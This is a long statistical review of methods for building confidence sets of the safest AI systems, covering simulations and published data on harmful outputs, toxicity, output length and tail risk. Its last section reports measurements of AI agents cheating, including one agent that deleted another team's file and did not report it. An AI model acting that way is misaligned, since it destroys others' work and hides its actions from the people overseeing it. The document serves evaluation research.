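Using several judges does not remove a bias they share. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they marked wrong answers as correct when they would have made the same mistake. The safety equivalent would be a judge that overlooks some systems' failures more than others'. Suppose system A fails on 4% of prompts and system B on 3%, but the judge misses 30% of A's failures and none of B's. A's measured failure rate is then 2.8%, so A looks safer, and adding prompts only increases confidence in the wrong ranking. To detect this, an evaluator needs trusted labels for a sample of each system's responses.

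## Simulation studies of coverage and set size

In a simulation, researchers choose the population, so they know which system is safest. They can count how often a procedure retains that system and how many others it keeps. If the procedure's true coverage is 95%, the standard error of the estimated coverage is 2.2 percentage points after 100 repetitions and 0.2 after 10,000. The main studies compare average losses and mostly simulate normal errors.

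### The experiments of Hansen, Lunde and Nason

Hansen and colleagues first simulated 10, 40 or 100 systems on 250 prompts, with 2,500 repetitions and a target of 90% coverage. Every loss had a standard deviation of 1, and the true means were evenly spaced from best to worst. Each cell below gives coverage and the average number of systems retained.

| Gap from best to worst | Correlation between systems | 10 systems | 40 systems | 100 systems |
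|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 88.5%, 9.6 | 88.2%, 38.7 | 88.0%, 97.0 |
| 0.32 | 0 | 99.0%, 6.5 | 98.0%, 25.3 | 97.5%, 59.9 |
| 0.32 | 0.95 | 100%, 1.5 | 98.4%, 6.4 | 97.6%, 15.0 |
| 2.53 | 0 | 100%, 1.1 | 99.2%, 3.6 | 98.1%, 8.8 |
| 2.53 | 0.95 | 100%, 1.0 | 100%, 1.1 | 99.8%, 2.1 |

When all the systems tied, coverage ranged from 87.0% to 89.8%, depending on the correlation and the number of systems. The standard error is 0.6 points, so the lowest figure is a small but real shortfall. With a single best system, coverage was at least 97%. Retaining 60 of 100 systems is understandable when the total gap is 0.32 standard deviations, because neighbouring systems then differ by only 0.003 standard deviations, which no method could detect with 250 prompts.

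The set sizes in the table may be too small, because this was probably the simulation study with the T-max programming error described earlier.

A second version of the experiment alternated calm and turbulent periods. In its most turbulent form, the kurtosis of the losses (the fourth moment divided by the squared variance) is about 21,800, compared with 3 for a normal distribution, though all the moments are still finite. When all the systems were tied, coverage rose to between 93% and 97.5%. With 100 uncorrelated systems and a gap of 0.32, the average set shrank from 59.9 systems to 39.7.

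That result gives only limited reassurance about extreme losses, because the design leaves out one-sided tails, such as that of a system with rare catastrophes. Turbulence multiplied every system's error by the same factor, and each error was as likely to be favourable as unfavourable, so the loss differences had balanced tails. Romano and Wolf found that the usual interval works fairly well in that case.

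Another experiment used ten systems, of which one, two or five were tied for best and the rest were worse by 0.2 standard deviations. The procedure needed about 800 prompts to remove all the inferior systems when there was one best system, and about 500 when two or five tied. Coverage with ties was close to 90% except in very small samples.

The last experiment compared 12 regression models over 10,000 repetitions. The outcome depended on one variable, and some models used a substitute that correlated 0.9 with it. In their supplementary tables, Hansen and colleagues vary how much of the outcome the true variable explains. The next table shows how often the 90% set kept the model with only the substitute when the criterion was goodness of fit.

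| Share explained by the true variable | 50 observations | 100 observations | 500 observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.7% | 99.4% | 84.9% |
| 50% | 90.5% | 54.8% | 0.0% |
| 90% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The procedure retained the correct model at least 99.8% of the time throughout. In the top row, the inferior model still had an average p-value of 0.41 with 500 observations, so a high p-value was weak evidence that a model was good.

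The criterion also affected the size of the set. With 500 observations and half the outcome explained, AIC and BIC, two common criteria that penalize complexity, rank the simplest correct model first. But the set based on AIC retained the model with all six variables 79% of the time, while the set based on BIC retained it less than 1% of the time.

### Weak signals in trading

Aparicio and López de Prado (2018), in *How Hard Is It to Pick the Right Model?*, tested the procedure on a trading problem and found that it needs a very high signal-to-noise ratio. When the signal is weak, the procedure lacks the power to remove many inferior strategies, but the set can still contain the best one at the stated confidence level.

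Trading is an especially noisy application. Suppose a strategy's average yearly profit equals the standard deviation of its yearly profit, which investors would consider good. Its average daily profit is then only 0.063 daily standard deviations, so a one-sided 5% test needs about 1,560 trading days, or more than six years, for an 80% chance of detecting that the strategy makes money. Telling it apart from a slightly worse strategy takes longer unless their profits are highly correlated. Safety evaluators have the same difficulty when two systems' failure rates are low and close.

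### Comparing each system with a weighted average of its rivals

Zhang, Lee and Lei (2024), in *Winners with Confidence*, try to get more power by comparing each system with a blend of its strongest rivals. For system r, their method works as follows:

1. Set aside one prompt, or one group of prompts, and average each rival's losses over the others.
2. Give each rival a weight proportional to exp(−λ × its average loss), and scale the weights to add up to 1.
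3. On each prompt set aside, subtract the weighted average of the rivals' losses from r's loss.
4. Repeat until every prompt has been set aside once, then divide the average difference by its standard error. At the 5% level, drop r if the result is 1.645 or more.

Poor weights reduce the test's power but do not make it invalid, as with the choice of rival in the split-sample test. Weighting makes the shift from one rival to another gradual. Using only the best-looking rival would be simpler, but changing one prompt could then switch the rival. Zhang and colleagues simulated 50 tied systems on 100 prompts and found that this instability made the test statistic visibly non-normal.

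λ controls how strongly the weights favour the best-looking rivals. All rivals count equally when λ is zero, and only the best-looking one counts when it is infinite. The theory requires λ to grow more slowly than the square root of the number of prompts, and the method chooses it from the data. In one simulation with 1,000 prompts, the median λ for a borderline system was 12.7 when the systems were uncorrelated and 25.8 when neighbouring systems had a correlation of 0.8. A rival whose average loss is 0.1 above the best rival's gets 28% of the best rival's weight when λ is 12.7 and 8% when it is 25.8.

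The proof assumes bounded scores, so it covers a five-point scale but not uncapped severity scores. The simulations used normal losses, with 100 systems, 1,000 prompts and 100 repetitions in each of 105 settings. Zhang and colleagues report that their method and three alternatives all reached the 95% coverage target. Their method usually retained the fewest inferior systems, and its advantage tended to grow with the correlation between systems.

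Coverage also fails for a two-step version of Gupta's rule that divides each system's average by that system's standard deviation. The rule assumes the standard deviations are known. Suppose two tied systems have independent normal losses with standard deviation 1, and the evaluator estimates the standard deviations from the data. The variance of the test statistic is then 2 + μ² instead of 2, where μ is the common mean. The chance of wrongly dropping a given system rises from 5% when μ is 0 to 17% when μ is 2 and 41% when μ is 10. A paired test avoids this problem by subtracting one system's losses from the other's and then estimating the standard deviation of the differences.

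### The comparisons by Kim and Ramdas

Kim and Ramdas compared their split-sample test with these methods on 100 systems and 1,000 prompts, using normal losses with a standard deviation of 1. They recorded how often each method eliminated one particular inferior system in three arrangements:

- **One leader:** one system has mean 0, and the other 99, including the inferior system, have mean 0.1.
- **Staircase:** the inferior system has mean 0.2, and the others rise in equal steps from 0.1 to 1.
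- **Close group:** three systems have mean 0, the inferior system has 0.05, and the other 96 have 10.

The two figures in each cell are for correlations of 0 and 0.8 between neighbouring systems.

| Method | One leader | Staircase | Close group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hansen and colleagues | 0%, 1% | 5%, 14% | 35%, 65% |
| Mogstad and colleagues | 23%, 98% | 36%, 98% | 7%, 38% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 10%, 18% | 43%, 69% | 43%, 79% |
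| Kim and Ramdas, noise-adjusted | 23%, 93% | 37%, 93% | 21%, 48% |
| The same, averaged over ten splits | 31%, 99% | 59%, 99% | 30%, 70% |

The original procedure did worst when a single system was best. T-max is weak in that setting because it compares each system with the average of the whole set, and each inferior system is only 0.001 worse than that average. T-R compares systems in pairs and might do better, but Kim and Ramdas report only one version of the procedure, run with an R package's default settings and fewer resamples.

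The method of Zhang and colleagues did best in the close group, but it wrongly eliminated a safest system there about 7% of the time, against a target of 5%. Zhang and colleagues ran only 100 repetitions per setting, so they might have missed an excess of two percentage points, and their simulations divided the prompts differently. Kim and Ramdas used 5,000 repetitions.

When there was one leader and the other 98 systems had 20 times the variance, the version of the split-sample test that picks the rival with the lowest average eliminated the inferior system only 4% to 5% of the time. Noisy systems often looked best by luck. The noise-adjusted version eliminated the inferior system 12% of the time without correlation and 84% of the time with a correlation of 0.8, so it is the better choice for comparing erratic systems with steady ones.

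Kim and Ramdas also tried pairwise t-tests with a Bonferroni correction. With one leader, their power fell from 15% to 2.5% as the correlation rose, although correlation should make paired comparisons easier. At a correlation of 0.8, a paired t-test with the same threshold would eliminate the inferior system about 96% of the time. The published figures match a t-test that ignores the pairing, so they should not count against paired tests with this correction, such as the sign-test set.

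### How guarantees for ties enlarge the set

The split-sample test gives pointwise coverage, so it can miss some of the systems tied for best. Kim and Ramdas simulated five systems tied for best among 100, with 1,000 prompts and no correlation. When the other 95 were 0.40 standard deviations worse, the basic test retained all five in 80% of runs, and its sets averaged 4.75 systems. The two-stage version, which aims for uniform coverage, retained all five in 96% of runs, and its sets averaged 4.95 systems.

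When the gap was 0.12, uniform coverage required a much larger increase in set size. The basic test retained 45.5 systems on average, with 82% uniform coverage, while the two-stage version retained 91.0, with 99.6%. A developer who wants to protect every tied system from exclusion may therefore get a shortlist that leaves out almost no systems.

### Running times and student competitions

For 100 systems and 1,000 prompts, the R package for the original procedure took 633 seconds with 5,000 resamples and 29 seconds with 100. The method of Zhang and colleagues took 0.09 seconds, that of Mogstad and colleagues 0.012 seconds, and the split-sample test at most 0.010 seconds. Averaging the split-sample test over ten splits raised its time to between 5 and 11 seconds. The software may cause much of the original procedure's slowness, since its inventors note in an appendix that a program needs to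 store only the systems' averages from each resample. Ten minutes is tolerable for one evaluation, but it makes large simulations slow.

Both research teams also applied the methods to classifiers that students submitted to two course competitions. Each prediction was scored as right or wrong, and the target coverage was 95%. The table shows the average set sizes that Kim and Ramdas obtained.

| Method | 2023: 44 models, 183 test cases | 2024: 39 models, 1,236 test cases |
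|---|---|---|
| Kim and Ramdas, averaged over 50 splits | 17.4 | 19.9 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 32.6 | 25.5 |
| Mogstad and colleagues | 38.6 | 28.7 |
| Hansen and colleagues | 43 | 37 |

Zhang and colleagues got somewhat different sizes for their own method, 36.4 and 25.8. Nobody knows which classifier was truly best, so these results cannot show whether the smaller sets had the nominal coverage.

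### Simulations with heavier tails

Kim and Ramdas repeated their experiments with losses from a t-distribution with three degrees of freedom. This distribution is heavy-tailed only in the weaker sense, because its tail exponent is 3 and its variance is finite. They compared the plain test with its median-of-means and Catoni versions.

The variance and the number of prompts were both three times as large as in the normal experiments, so the averages were equally precise. The next table covers the arrangement with one leader. Its last row is a calculation for the sign-test set, which the study did not include, and counts only eliminations by the leader.

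| Method | Normal, correlation 0 | Normal, correlation 0.8 | t-distribution, correlation 0 | t-distribution, correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain test, noise-adjusted | 23% | 93% | 23% | 94% |
| Median-of-means version | – | – | 18% | 83% |
| Catoni version | – | – | 24% | 94% |
| Sign-test set | 7% | 75% | 33% | over 99% |

Heavier tails did not reduce the plain test's power once the sample was large enough to offset the variance. The Catoni version performed similarly, while median-of-means performed worse here and about equally well in the close group. The rate of wrongful eliminations was at most 5.7% for all versions, against a target of 5%.

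The sign-test set is weaker than the plain test for normal losses but stronger for t-distributed ones. The comparison is fair because the loss differences are symmetric, so the system with the lowest mean also wins the most prompts. Symmetry also makes the design easy for methods that compare averages. As in the turbulent experiment of Hansen and colleagues, one random factor multiplies every system's error on a prompt, and no system has a catastrophic tail of its own.

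For small samples, Chandra and Xie instead simulate the noise in the data and keep the rankings compatible with it, which gives a guarantee at any sample size. But their method requires a known noise distribution and assumes that no two systems have equal true values. Evaluators rarely know the distribution of extreme harm. Testing such a method with Laplace noise, a common choice for tails heavier than those of the normal distribution, would not show how it performs under infinite variance, because all moments of the Laplace distribution are finite.

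### An experiment for safety data

Good coverage in a few simulated populations cannot prove a general claim of coverage, although one population with poor coverage is enough to refute it. Simulation is better suited to measuring power and how badly a method fails when a known assumption is false.

None of these studies combines infinite variance, clustered prompts and mostly zero scores. An experiment could do so with 20 paraphrases of each template and the following steps:

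1. For each system and template, draw a failure probability from a beta distribution with parameters q(1 − ρ)/ρ and (1 − q)(1 − ρ)/ρ. Here q is the system's overall failure rate and ρ is the correlation between failures on the same template.
2. Use that probability to decide whether the system fails on each paraphrase. A harmless response scores 0.
3. Give each failure a severity of U^(−1/a), where U is a random number between 0 and 1. With a = 1.5, severities start at 1 and have infinite variance.

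The experiment should compare 5 or 20 systems on 100, 400 or 1,600 templates, with either ρ = 0.3 or independent failures. It should also include a = 2.5, to separate the effect of infinite variance from that of clustering. In some runs, systems should share dangerous templates, since that changes how often their failures coincide.

The simulations need three kinds of population. In a complete tie, all the systems have the same q and a, so every elimination is an error. In a population where the definitions agree, one system fails on 0.5% of prompts and the rest fail on 2%, with the same distribution of severity. In a population where the definitions conflict, system A fails on 1% of prompts with a = 1.5, while system B fails on 2% with a severity of exactly 1. A's mean severity is 0.03 and B's is 0.02, so B is safer by the mean, but A fails less often and wins more prompts.

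The candidate methods should include T-R with an ordinary bootstrap, T-R with a bootstrap of whole templates, and the split-sample test with whole templates assigned to each half. For pairwise wins, they should include the sign test on all prompts, the sign test on one random prompt per template, and the sign-flip test on each template's margin. The results, from 10,000 repetitions, should include pointwise and uniform coverage under each definition of "safest", the average set size, and how often the set is empty.

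Theory predicts that with 100 templates, the sign test on one prompt per template will eliminate almost no systems. A system that fails on 2% of prompts would fail only about twice, but eliminating one of five systems requires at least seven discordant prompts.

Methods that use every paraphrase have more data, but less than the number of prompts suggests, because failures cluster within templates. At q = 1% and ρ = 0.3, a system is expected to fail on 20 of the 2,000 prompts, and those failures come from about six of the 100 templates. The 100 templates exceed the conventional minimum of 50 clusters for cluster-robust standard errors, but about 94 of them contain no failures by that system.

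## Severity scores measured on real AI systems

Most published severity scores have a maximum, so they cannot have infinite variance. A few high values can still dominate them, and converting them into money or lives can create heavy tails that the scores lack. None of the studies discussed here constructed a model confidence set, but some published enough data to estimate what one would contain.

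### Factual errors

*ERRORQUAKE* measures how serious language models' factual errors are. Automated judges scored answers by 21 open-weight models on a scale from 0 (correct) to 4 (largely fabricated, such as an invented court case), in steps of 0.5. A stretched exponential fitted the error scores best for 13 models, a power law with a cutoff for four, and a plain exponential for four. An ordinary power law was not the best fit for any model.

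The study summarizes each model's tail by a slope b, borrowed from earthquake research. The number of errors with severity m or more is proportional to 10^(−bm), so it falls tenfold with each extra point of severity when b = 1, and more slowly when b is smaller. In the main result, 85 of the 210 pairs of models had error rates within five percentage points of each other but slopes whose 95% intervals did not overlap.

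The count of 85 is hard to verify. It supposedly comes from human scores, but the human study covered only 519 answers from 15 models, which form 105 pairs. The paper also mentions 186,521 human-scored answers, but the appendix it cites for them describes only automated scoring. With automated scores, the count is 31. The paper also reports 10,000 queries, but its eight subjects, each with five difficulty levels of 100 queries, make only 4,000. An earlier version had 4,000 queries, and some of the results still come from that version.

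The paper's clearest example compares DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B. Both gave wrong answers to about 59% of queries, but DeepSeek's slope was 0.655 and Ministral's was 1.122, so DeepSeek should have the heavier tail. The table shows their errors per million queries.

| Severity | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Ministral-14B |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 or more | 11,028 | 18,291 |
| 3 or more | 4,261 | 4,260 |
| 3.5 or more | 501 | 752 |

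DeepSeek and Ministral each made about 17 errors of severity 3 or more in the actual sample. In the 10,000-query version, the study fitted DeepSeek's slope to all errors of severity 0.5 or more but Ministral's only to those of 2.5 or more, which probably explains much of the gap between the two models.

The judges often disagreed. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, single judges' scores had a reliability of 0.37 and the average of two judges 0.55, compared with 0.85 for the average of three human raters. A human expert checked 340 answers that judges had scored 2 and found that a third deserved 0 or 0.5. Using only the first judge's score reduces the number of differing pairs to seven, and using the lower of the two scores raises it to 58.

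The study also failed several of its own robustness checks. Reducing the scale to five levels, the number many safety evaluations use, produced a ranking of slopes that had a correlation of only 0.16 with the original, against a target of 0.85. Predictions of the number of severe errors on hard queries, based on errors on easy ones, were within a factor of 1.5 for only four of the 21 models and too low for the other 17.

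A count of errors above a threshold can define the safest system, but a slope can't because it ignores how often errors occur. Llama 4 Maverick had the fewest errors of severity 3 or more, about 12 in 4,000 queries, and six other models had between 13 and 20. With 21 systems, the 95% sign-test set can eliminate a system only if that system has at least nine more such errors than another. If all the models answered the same queries, the set would therefore retain at least these seven.

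### Toxicity and the choice of scale

Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, examined four open-weight models that each completed 30,000 prompts. An automated classifier scored the toxicity of each completion from 0 to 1. Zhou estimated the tail index ξ, which for a power law is 1 divided by the tail exponent. A value of 0.5 or more means infinite variance, and 1 or more means an infinite mean. An exponential tail has ξ = 0, and a negative ξ means the distribution has an upper limit.

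| System | ξ, original scores (top 5%) | Implied tail exponent | ξ, transformed scores (top 1%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.91 | 1.10 | −0.004 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.98 | 1.02 | −0.055 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.93 | 1.07 | −0.099 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 1.21 | 0.83 | −0.179 |

The estimates for the original scores cannot be literally correct, since a score that never exceeds 1 has a finite mean and variance. The standard curve for extreme values also fitted the scores of three of the four models badly. For Mistral Nemo, fitting the top 1% of scores instead of the top 5% changed ξ from 1.21 to −1.01, because many of its highest scores were bunched just below 1.

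Zhou replaced each score s with its logit, log(s/(1 − s)), which stretches both ends of the scale. The apparent heavy tails disappeared, and Zhou concludes that the upper limit on scores had produced them. But the transform can also hide a real power law. Most of these scores were tiny, and for small scores the logit is close to the logarithm, which turns a power-law tail into an exponential one. The tail index therefore depends on the scale as well as on the systems, while ranks are the same on both scales.

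Small samples can also create apparent differences between tails. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, Zhou compared Qwen2.5-3B with a version of itself that had random noise added to its internal representation of the prompt. The estimates of ξ were 0.69 and 0.97, a difference of 0.28, but each estimate used only the top 5% of completions, which was 100. With 30,000 prompts, the difference shrank to 0.009.

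Smaller differences in ξ require many more scores to detect. Detecting a difference of Δ with 80% power requires at least about 15.7(1 + ξ)²/Δ² scores in each system's tail. For Δ = 0.1 and ξ = 0, that is 1,570 scores, or 31,400 prompts if the tail is the top 5%. At ξ = 0.9, the same difference requires about 113,000 prompts. A benchmark of 1,000 prompts is therefore far too small for an evaluator to choose between averages and ranks by estimating the tail.

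The study does not show that the four models have the same tail shape. Only one of the six pairs was similar enough in both mean and tail average to qualify for the final comparison. That pair's difference in the tail shape parameter ξ was 0.095, just below the required 0.1, and the test has only about a 46% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.1.

There is less evidence on scores without a maximum. Zhou cites Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, who found light tails in the raw scores of two reward models, which rate responses during training.

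Averages can be unreliable in small samples even when scores have a maximum. Suppose a system scores 4 on one prompt in 1,000 and 0 on the rest. About 61% of samples of 500 prompts contain no failures, so their average and standard error are both zero. The usual 95% interval then contains only 0 and misses the true mean of 0.004. Its coverage is therefore at most about 39%, even though every moment of the distribution is finite.

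### From scores to losses

A severity scale can compress very different losses into neighbouring scores. Earthquake magnitudes, for example, are logarithmic by design. If each extra point on the scale in *ERRORQUAKE* meant ten times the loss, an exponential tail in the scores would become a power law in the losses, with the slope b as its tail exponent. In the 10,000-query version, b ranges from 0.60 to 1.25. If the scale also had no upper limit, the losses would have infinite variance for all 21 models and an infinite mean for 13 of them.

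If each point only doubled the loss, the tail exponents would range from about 2.0 to 4.2, and nearly all the variances would be finite. We cannot tell from the scores which conversion is right. The maximum score of 4 also keeps the converted losses finite, unless that score covers everything from a serious incident to a catastrophe.

Some other hazards do cause losses with very heavy tails. *Power-Law Distributions in Empirical Data* (Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, 2009) reports estimates equivalent to tail exponents of about 1.4 for deaths in terrorist attacks and 0.7 for the intensity of wars. *Heavy-Tailed Distribution of Cyber-Risks* (Maillart and Sornette, 2010) estimates an exponent of about 0.7 for the number of personal records lost in data breaches. These figures suggest that an evaluator who converts severities into deaths or lost records should not assume a finite variance, although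 they do not measure harm caused by AI.

For AI systems themselves, there is some direct evidence on one kind of loss, the cost of excessively long output. Providers usually charge by the token, which is a word or part of a word. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimated how often models produce very long outputs:

1. Generate 1,000 artificial prompts by a fixed random process and measure the length of each output.
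2. Keep the tenth of the prompts with the longest outputs.
3. Make random changes to these prompts, keeping only changes whose outputs are still at least as long as the cutoff.
4. Repeat until enough outputs reach the target length, then multiply the probabilities from each round.

Two rounds at 10% each reach the top 1% of outputs, and three rounds reach the top 0.1%. The table shows the output length in tokens at each of these points for two commercial models.

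| System | Top 10% | Top 1% | Top 0.1% | Final estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, medium reasoning effort | 492 | 1,022 | 2,243 | 0.023% reach 6,000 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high reasoning effort | 878 | 1,719 | 8,118 | 0.034% reach 20,000 |
| GPT-5.4, highest reasoning effort tested | 3,706 | – | – | 1.3% reach 20,000 |

These figures give a rough tail exponent for each range of lengths. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high effort, the exponent is about 3.4 between 878 and 1,719 tokens but only about 1.2 between 8,118 and 20,000. For GPT-5.4, it is also about 1.2 between 3,706 and 20,000. In those upper ranges, output length behaves like a loss with infinite variance, although the limit on it keeps the true variance finite.

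The prompts were strings of tokens selected by a random process, not user requests, and the provider's safety filter blocked 73% of those sent to Claude. The results depend heavily on the prompts. When Eshra and colleagues changed the vocabulary used to build them, the estimated chance that Nemotron Nano 9B v2 would reach 20,000 tokens fell from 54.5% to 0.93%. On a common set of prompts, this estimate ranged from 0.13% to 100% across the ten open-weight models.

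This approach defines the safest system as the one least likely to exceed a length threshold. Its later rounds use different prompts for each system, so a sign-test set could use only the first round, provided every system received the same prompts in that round.

### Rare harmful responses

A system's failures can be rare because few prompts cause them, or because a prompt causes them only occasionally. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) studied the second kind by asking five models the same 313 harmful questions 10,000 times each, without jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat safeguards). The table compares these samples with a single response generated by always choosing the most likely next token.

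| System | Questions with a harmful single response | Questions with at least one harmful response in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

These published totals are enough to build a model confidence set. Suppose a system fails on a question if any of its 10,000 responses is harmful. Phi-4 then fails on about 85 questions and Olmo 3 on 56. The evidence against Phi-4 is weakest if the two systems never fail on the same question, which gives Phi-4 85 losses and 56 wins. Even then, the one-sided p-value is about 0.009, below the threshold of 0.0125 for five systems. The other three systems do worse. If the questions were independent draws, the 95% sign-test set would contain only Olmo 3.

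However, this definition gives the same weight to a question that causes harm once in 10,000 responses as to one that causes it every time. It is also very sensitive to mistakes by the automated judge. If the judge wrongly labelled one harmless response in 10,000 as harmful, a perfectly safe system would appear to fail on 63% of questions, although its average rate of harmful responses would hardly change.

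Sampling every question 10,000 times takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activations to make harmful responses more common, then correct for this by weighting each harmful response by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. With 500 samples, this method can estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. It requires access to the model's weights, so outside evaluators cannot use it on most commercial systems.

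Ordinary paraphrases can greatly change the probability of harm. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated probability rose from about one in a million to 19% for the worst of 25 paraphrases. The lower estimate is too small to check with 10,000 direct samples, but direct sampling confirmed that the riskiest paraphrases produced harm sooner. An evaluator who tests one paraphrase per template keeps the sign test exact but can easily miss the wording that causes a failure.

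*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* goes a step further and predicts failures among prompts that nobody has tested. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates the probability of a harmful response for each test prompt and extrapolates the highest of these probabilities to the much larger number of prompts that a deployed system receives. If F(τ) is the share of prompts whose probability of harm is at most τ, the chance that at least one of n independent prompts exceeds τ is

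1 − F(τ)^n.

If one prompt in 100,000 exceeds τ, a test of 1,000 prompts has a 1% chance of including such a prompt, while a deployment with a million prompts will almost certainly encounter one. The forecasts assume that the tested prompts are representative. The paper leaves uncertainty estimates and tests of the fitted tail to future work, and without them an evaluator cannot tell whether two systems' forecasts differ by more than chance.

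Angell and colleagues tested a similar forecast on 7,725 paraphrases of 309 questions, 25 per question, using a random 30% of the paraphrases to predict the rest. The predictions were close, but the random split made the task easier because nearly every question had paraphrases in both groups. A better test would keep all the paraphrases of each question in the same group.

### The worst 5% of prompts

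Abhishek and colleagues define the safest system as the one with the lowest average severity over the worst 5% of prompts. They estimated the uncertainty by resampling the 901 prompts 10,000 times, using the same prompts for every system each time. The table includes the five systems with the lowest tail averages and the one with the highest. It also gives each system's average rank, found by ranking the 11 systems on each prompt and averaging over all prompts. Lower ranks are safer.

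| System | Average over the worst 5% | 95% interval | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.69 | 1.31 to 2.00 | 4.13 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.50 | 3.15 to 3.83 | 4.99 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.78 | 3.30 to 4.25 | 5.15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.87 | 3.48 to 4.27 | 5.14 |
| Qwen3-235B | 3.90 | 3.34 to 4.67 | 5.26 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 8.40 | 6.89 to 10.17 | 8.27 |

These intervals can be used to build an approximate model confidence set. Even if the errors in two systems' averages combine in the worst possible way, Claude Sonnet 4.5 leads every rival by more than four standard errors. With ten rivals, a lead of about 2.6 standard errors is enough to exclude a rival from a 95% set, so the set would contain only Claude Sonnet 4.5 if the intervals are trustworthy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is also the safest system by average rank.

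The intervals have weaknesses. The worst 5% contains only about 45 prompts, and some of the prompts come from BBQ, a bias benchmark built from templates, so they may not be independent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was also one of the three judges. When Abhishek and colleagues removed the scores it gave, the order changed for three of the 55 pairs of systems.

Part of the severities' long tail also comes from a transformation. The judges' scores gave a number h between 0 and 1 for each of four types of harm. Abhishek and colleagues converted each h to −log(1 − h + 0.000001) and added the four results. An h of 0.9 becomes 2.3 and an h of 0.99 becomes 4.6, so small differences near the maximum become large. The added constant limits the result for each type of harm to 13.8, so the distributions that the paper calls heavy-tailed have finite variance.

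The 95% interval for the difference in tail averages excluded zero for 44 of the 55 pairs, with no correction for the number of pairs. Abhishek and colleagues also ran Wilcoxon signed-rank tests on all the prompts with Holm's correction and found significant differences for 48 pairs. They recommend sorting systems into risk tiers instead of ranking them strictly. But a tier has no stated probability of containing the safest system, so it is not a confidence set. Constructing a sign-test set would require the number of prompts on which each system beat each rival, which can't be recovered from average ranks.

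GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-Chat rank seventh and eighth by both mean and tail measures in the paper's table, although the paper also presents them as an example of the two rankings disagreeing.

### Tests of stochastic dominance

Nitsure and colleagues compare whole distributions by testing for first-order and second-order stochastic dominance. In practice two distributions often cross, so researchers also use Leshno and Levy's (2002) almost stochastic dominance, which tolerates small violations. A common way to measure the violation is to sort each system's severities, square the differences between the two lists, and calculate the share of the total that comes from differences contradicting the claimed dominance.

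In the earlier example, where system A has one disaster in 1,000 prompts, A beats B by 1 in 999 places and loses by 9,998 in one. The squared differences add up to 999 in A's favour and about 100 million in B's. The violation is therefore only 0.001%, and B almost dominates A even in the first-order sense. Squaring gives the single disaster even more influence than it has on the mean, and the measure can break down when the variance is infinite.

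Second-order dominance also depends on the scale, since B no longer dominates A after a logarithmic transformation. But when scores are bounded and the scale is agreed, dominance has an advantage over a single tail average because the evaluator doesn't have to choose between averaging the worst 5% and the worst 1%. Zhou notes that it also avoids estimating the shape of the tail. On toxicity data, Zhou reports that the resulting rankings disagreed with those based on mean win rates.

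Nitsure and colleagues use large-sample approximations and the bootstrap to judge significance, and they report rankings, which do not contain enough information to construct a confidence set. An evaluator with the underlying scores could test every pair, correct for the number of rivals and eliminate any system that a rival significantly dominates. The guarantee would then cover every system that no other system dominates. If most pairs of distributions crossed, the set would be large however much data the evaluator collected.

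### Cheating by AI agents

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched a public record of safety tests, including one that measures cheating by AI agents in 20 models. According to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the cheating score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios, so lower is better. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared cache but deleted a file another team was still using and did not report the deletion.

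OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least often, in 0.8% of runs, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most often, in 62.8%. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1% of runs, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs.

The safest system by this measure is the one that cheats least often, with every scenario weighted equally. All cheating counts the same, whether a colleague loses a file or a company loses its database. In the headline of *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Cawley (2026) treats minor cheating as a warning of worse behaviour when more is at stake. That is plausible, but the cheating rate does not test it. In *ERRORQUAKE*, errors on easy queries partly predicted which models would make more severe errors on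 hard ones, but not how many severe errors they would make.

These rates are less precise than the number of runs implies. Faisal reports that Gray Swan repeated each variant of a scenario five times and that the 25 scenarios take place in 11 environments. Repeated runs do not add scenarios, so the evaluator has at most 25 independent comparisons, and perhaps only 11 if scenarios in the same environment tend to cause the same failures.

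With 20 systems, a sign test that counts each scenario once can eliminate a system only if that system cheats more often than some rival in at least nine scenarios. Gemini 3.8 Flash's average is so high that it must have cheated more often than GPT-6.2 Astra in at least 16. If the scenarios are independent, the test would eliminate Gemini as long as Astra cheated more often in at most three others.

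The comparison between Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 is much less certain. Fable, which averaged 4.1%, may have cheated in every run of one scenario and hardly ever elsewhere, in which case the test would not eliminate it. It may instead have cheated in about 11% of runs in each of nine scenarios. If Astra's few cheating runs all came from a tenth scenario, Fable would then have nine losses and one win, which is still not enough to eliminate it among 20 systems. Both patterns fit the same overall percentages, so a confidence set would require each system's results for each scenario.
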